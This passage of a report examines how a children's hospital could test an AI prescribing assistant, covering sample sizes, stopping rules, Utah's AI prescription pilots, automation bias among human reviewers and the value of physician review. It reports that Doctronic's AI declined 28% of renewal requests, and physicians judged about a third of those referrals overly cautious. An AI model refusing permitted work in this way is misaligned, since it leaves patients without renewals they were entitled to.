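The target rate is itself uncertain, because six errors in 9,635 orders are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 4,400 to one in 740. Showing that the assistant's error rate is below the lowest of these would take about 13,000 orders without an error. The rule also assumes that the orders are independent, and 4,800 orders for a few hundred similar children would provide less information than 4,800 independent ones.

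### Introducing the assistant in stages

Silent running cannot show how doctors respond to the proposals. To find out, the hospital can introduce the assistant ward by ward in random order, as in the Sydney trial, with a doctor approving every dose. The wards still waiting for it serve as the comparison group.

The table shows how many orders each group would need to detect a halving of each error rate, estimated from the Sydney rates for paper orders with the same standard formula as for the Boston study.

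| Outcome | Rate on paper | Orders in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 6.7% | about 670 |
| Error that could cause harm needing treatment, or worse | 3.7% | about 1,250 |
| Error that could cause permanent harm or death | 0.56% | about 8,400 |
| Potentially fatal error | 0.06% | about 76,000 |

These figures are minimums, because correcting for the similarity of orders on the same ward, under the same assumptions as before, would make each about six times as large. Detecting a smaller benefit, such as a fall of a quarter in the second row's errors, would take about 5,800 orders in each group before the correction and 35,000 after it, which is roughly as many as the whole Sydney study reviewed. One hospital could measure a large change in wrong doses, but it would need to work with other hospitals to compare potentially fatal errors. Until hospitals run such a trial together, the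 planted orders and the silent test are the main evidence on the worst errors.

The hospital should keep measuring for at least a year, because in Sydney potential harm rose at first and errors fell only later. The AI supplier may also replace the model during that time, so the hospital should repeat the planted orders before every update goes live.

Testing also needs stopping rules, written before the first live order. The hospital should stop the assistant at once if it orders a tenfold overdose of a high-risk medicine, even if a nurse catches the error. For other serious errors, the hospital can set a limit. Suppose it will tolerate one serious error in 1,000 orders and pauses the assistant after three in any block of 500. If the true rate is one in 1,000, each block has a 1.4% chance of a needless pause, and 20 blocks have a 25% chance of at least one. If the true rate is ten times higher,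 the rule has an 88% chance of pausing the assistant within the first block. That protection usually justifies the risk of a needless pause, provided that staff can still prescribe safely without the assistant.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah already lets AI systems prescribe under a programme that relaxes particular state rules for one company at a time. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne from a short list of creams and other topical drugs. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

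Accounts of the pilot's stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients with daily reviews. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as people under 18 and pregnant women.

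If nothing goes seriously wrong for the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious failures could still be 3%. After 500 patients without a serious failure, it could still be 0.6%, or one in 167, which is about the share of paper orders in Sydney that could have caused permanent harm or death. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, since a poor choice is more likely to irritate the skin than to endanger a life.

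The rule about hard stops is weaker than it appears because only patients who should trigger a hard stop test it. If one applicant in ten should trigger one, 300 applicants provide 30 tests, and an AI that passed all 30 could still miss about 10% of such patients in the long run. Later checks may also be slow to find rare failures. If physicians review 10% of prescriptions, the state's minimum for long-term audits, they would see a failure that affects one prescription in 1,000 about once for every 10,000 prescriptions issued.

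The larger pilot, run by the company Doctronic, covers renewals of about 190 drugs. Its reported agreement rates vary with whose decisions are counted. In January, Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. In the pilot's first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second physician reviewed the cases that the first had not approved, which brought the share approved by either physician to 97%. A hospital should report the rates after the first review and after the final one separately, because reviewing only the unapproved cases again can raise the rate but not lower it.

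The AI also declined to renew 28% of requests, and physicians judged 31% of those referrals, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. Oskowitz, a co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The earlier agreement rate would no longer describe the system after such a change.

By September, Doctronic had received 2,317 renewal requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Those 13 would be 0.6% of the total if physicians had reviewed every request, but more than 2% if they had reviewed only the completed renewals. The company has reported no adverse events. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the data.

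Utah has corrected one weakness in the design. Under the original agreement, Doctronic could move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, or little more than one for each drug on its list. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines, so a good result for blood-pressure drugs no longer counts as evidence about blood thinners. No failures among the 250 prescriptions in a group would indicate a failure rate below 1.2% for that group.

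### Why acne creams do not test children's doses

Neither pilot tests weight-based dosing. An acne cream comes in fixed strengths, and the patient's weight does not affect the choice. The renewal systems may repeat an existing prescription, but only a physician may change its dose or frequency. No AI in these pilots has to find a child's weight, choose a dose per kilogram or convert milligrams to millilitres. After 500 acne prescriptions, n, the number of opportunities for a tenfold dosing error, is still zero, so 3 ÷ n gives no upper bound on the error rate.

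The patients also differ. The acne pilot excludes anyone under 18 and anyone with organ impairment, while a children's hospital has to prescribe for newborns and children whose kidneys have failed. A nurse also can't take back a morphine injection, whereas an adult who gets the wrong cream can stop using it.

Utah's policy office similarly requires more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. A hospital could adopt some of the office's methods, including published benchmarks, exclusion rules and a return to full human review after a severe adverse event. But it could not reuse the failure rates from Utah, and would have to measure new ones for children, separately for each group of drugs with different risks.

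### Testing the reviewer with the tool

Most plans for AI prescribing rely on a person to catch the tool's mistakes, so the hospital has to test them together:

wrong doses = wrong proposals × share the reviewer misses + correct proposals × share the reviewer spoils

Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 proposals and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors but wrongly changes one in every 500 correct proposals leaves about 70 wrong doses. If the reviewer catches only 10% of the errors, about 110 wrong doses remain, slightly more than with no review.

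Automation bias makes the lower figure plausible. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues (2017) asked 120 students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. The software gave correct alerts in some cases, wrong ones in others, and none in the rest. Compared with having no alerts, correct alerts reduced the errors students missed by 38% in simple cases and 39% in complex ones. When the software failed to warn of a real problem, students missed 33% more errors in simple cases and 27% more in complex ones than they did with no help. False warnings misled them in 66% of simple cases and 52% of complex ones. Interruptions made no clear difference.

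These were students in a simulation, and experienced prescribers may be harder to mislead. But a more recent trial found a similar effect in qualified doctors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to see either correct advice from ChatGPT or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Doctors who saw only correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw some wrong advice scored 73.3%. The trial tested diagnosis, so the size of the effect may differ for doses, which a doctor can recalculate.

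Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they would be on a ward. Wrong advice in half of the cases can make a doctor suspicious, whereas a doctor who has approved 200 good doses in a row may hardly look at the next. Planted errors must therefore be rare in a realistic test, which makes the test long. Measuring the detection rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 planted errors. At one error in 50 orders, that means 4,800 orders, spread over many reviewers. If the hospital plants errors in its live system, the software must withdraw each one before the pharmacy can act on it.

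The test should compare ways of presenting the assistant's proposal. Some reviewers could see it immediately, while others enter their own dose first. A third group should prescribe without the assistant, because the hospital needs to know whether doctors do better with it than alone.

Normand and colleagues tried to estimate their reviewer's bias without a comparison group. They ran the model ten times on each patient, calculated how often it would repeat its first verdict, and treated that rate as the most agreement an unbiased reviewer could show. Agreement above this limit is a useful warning sign, but the limit is slightly too low. If a model gives the right verdict in 90% of runs, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 90% of the time, but two runs would match only 82% of the time. A cleaner test is to have some reviewers judge the cases without seeing the model's answer.

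### How much autonomy to allow

Supporters of autonomy argue that human review often adds delay without much protection. The low detection rates in Sydney partly support this argument, but those rates come from staff doing their ordinary work, not from reviewers with time to recalculate each dose.

Delays in prescribing can also harm patients. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) cites provider shortages and the cost of care as reasons patients struggle to renew prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Nobody has shown that faster renewals would prevent the 37,500 deaths these figures imply. In a children's hospital, the more immediate concern is a child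 with sepsis who needs an antibiotic while the only doctor on duty is busy elsewhere.

Supporters of mandatory review argue that the software may lack relevant information about a patient. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he points out that blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list, can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer. A critique in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, says that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" and that public documents do not show that the system can access test results or doctors' notes.

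In April 2026, Smith's board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that the safeguards were meant to match the normal standard of care. Two months later, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for physician oversight. The state points out that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. This helps to settle who is responsible, but physicians can't catch errors in orders they haven't read.

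A wrong rule in an assistant, like a mistake in a fixed formula, would also affect many more children than one doctor's memory lapse. This is a strong reason for people to review at least a sample of orders, and every order when the drug or the model is new.

Three measurements would help most in deciding whether human review is worth the delay: how often the assistant makes a serious error, how many of those errors reviewers catch, and how long review delays treatment. Suppose the assistant makes one serious error in 1,000 orders, reviewers catch half of these errors, and each review delays treatment by 20 minutes. On average, reviewers would then check 2,000 orders to prevent one serious error, and the delays would total about 670 hours. If the assistant made one serious error in 100,000 orders, the delays would total about 67,000 hours for each error prevented.

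Whether waiting for approval is worthwhile depends on the drug. A twenty-minute delay matters little for a vitamin but a great deal for a drug needed to stop a child's seizure. A trial could randomly assign wards to approval before each dose or review afterwards, with ordinary prescribing as the comparison. It would need to record serious errors that reach children, time to the first dose, and harm from errors or delays. Utah's pilots have no such comparison group. The state acknowledged in an early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

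The decision need not be the same for every order. If the drug has a wide safety margin, the child's weight is recent and a tested formula is used to calculate the dose, a hospital could reasonably try reviewing orders afterwards once the assistant has passed the earlier tests. A first dose of morphine for a newborn should still wait for a person to recalculate it, because a tenfold overdose can stop the baby's breathing before anyone reviews the order. In an emergency, a table of precalculated doses can avoid much of the delay without giving the assistant more autonomy.
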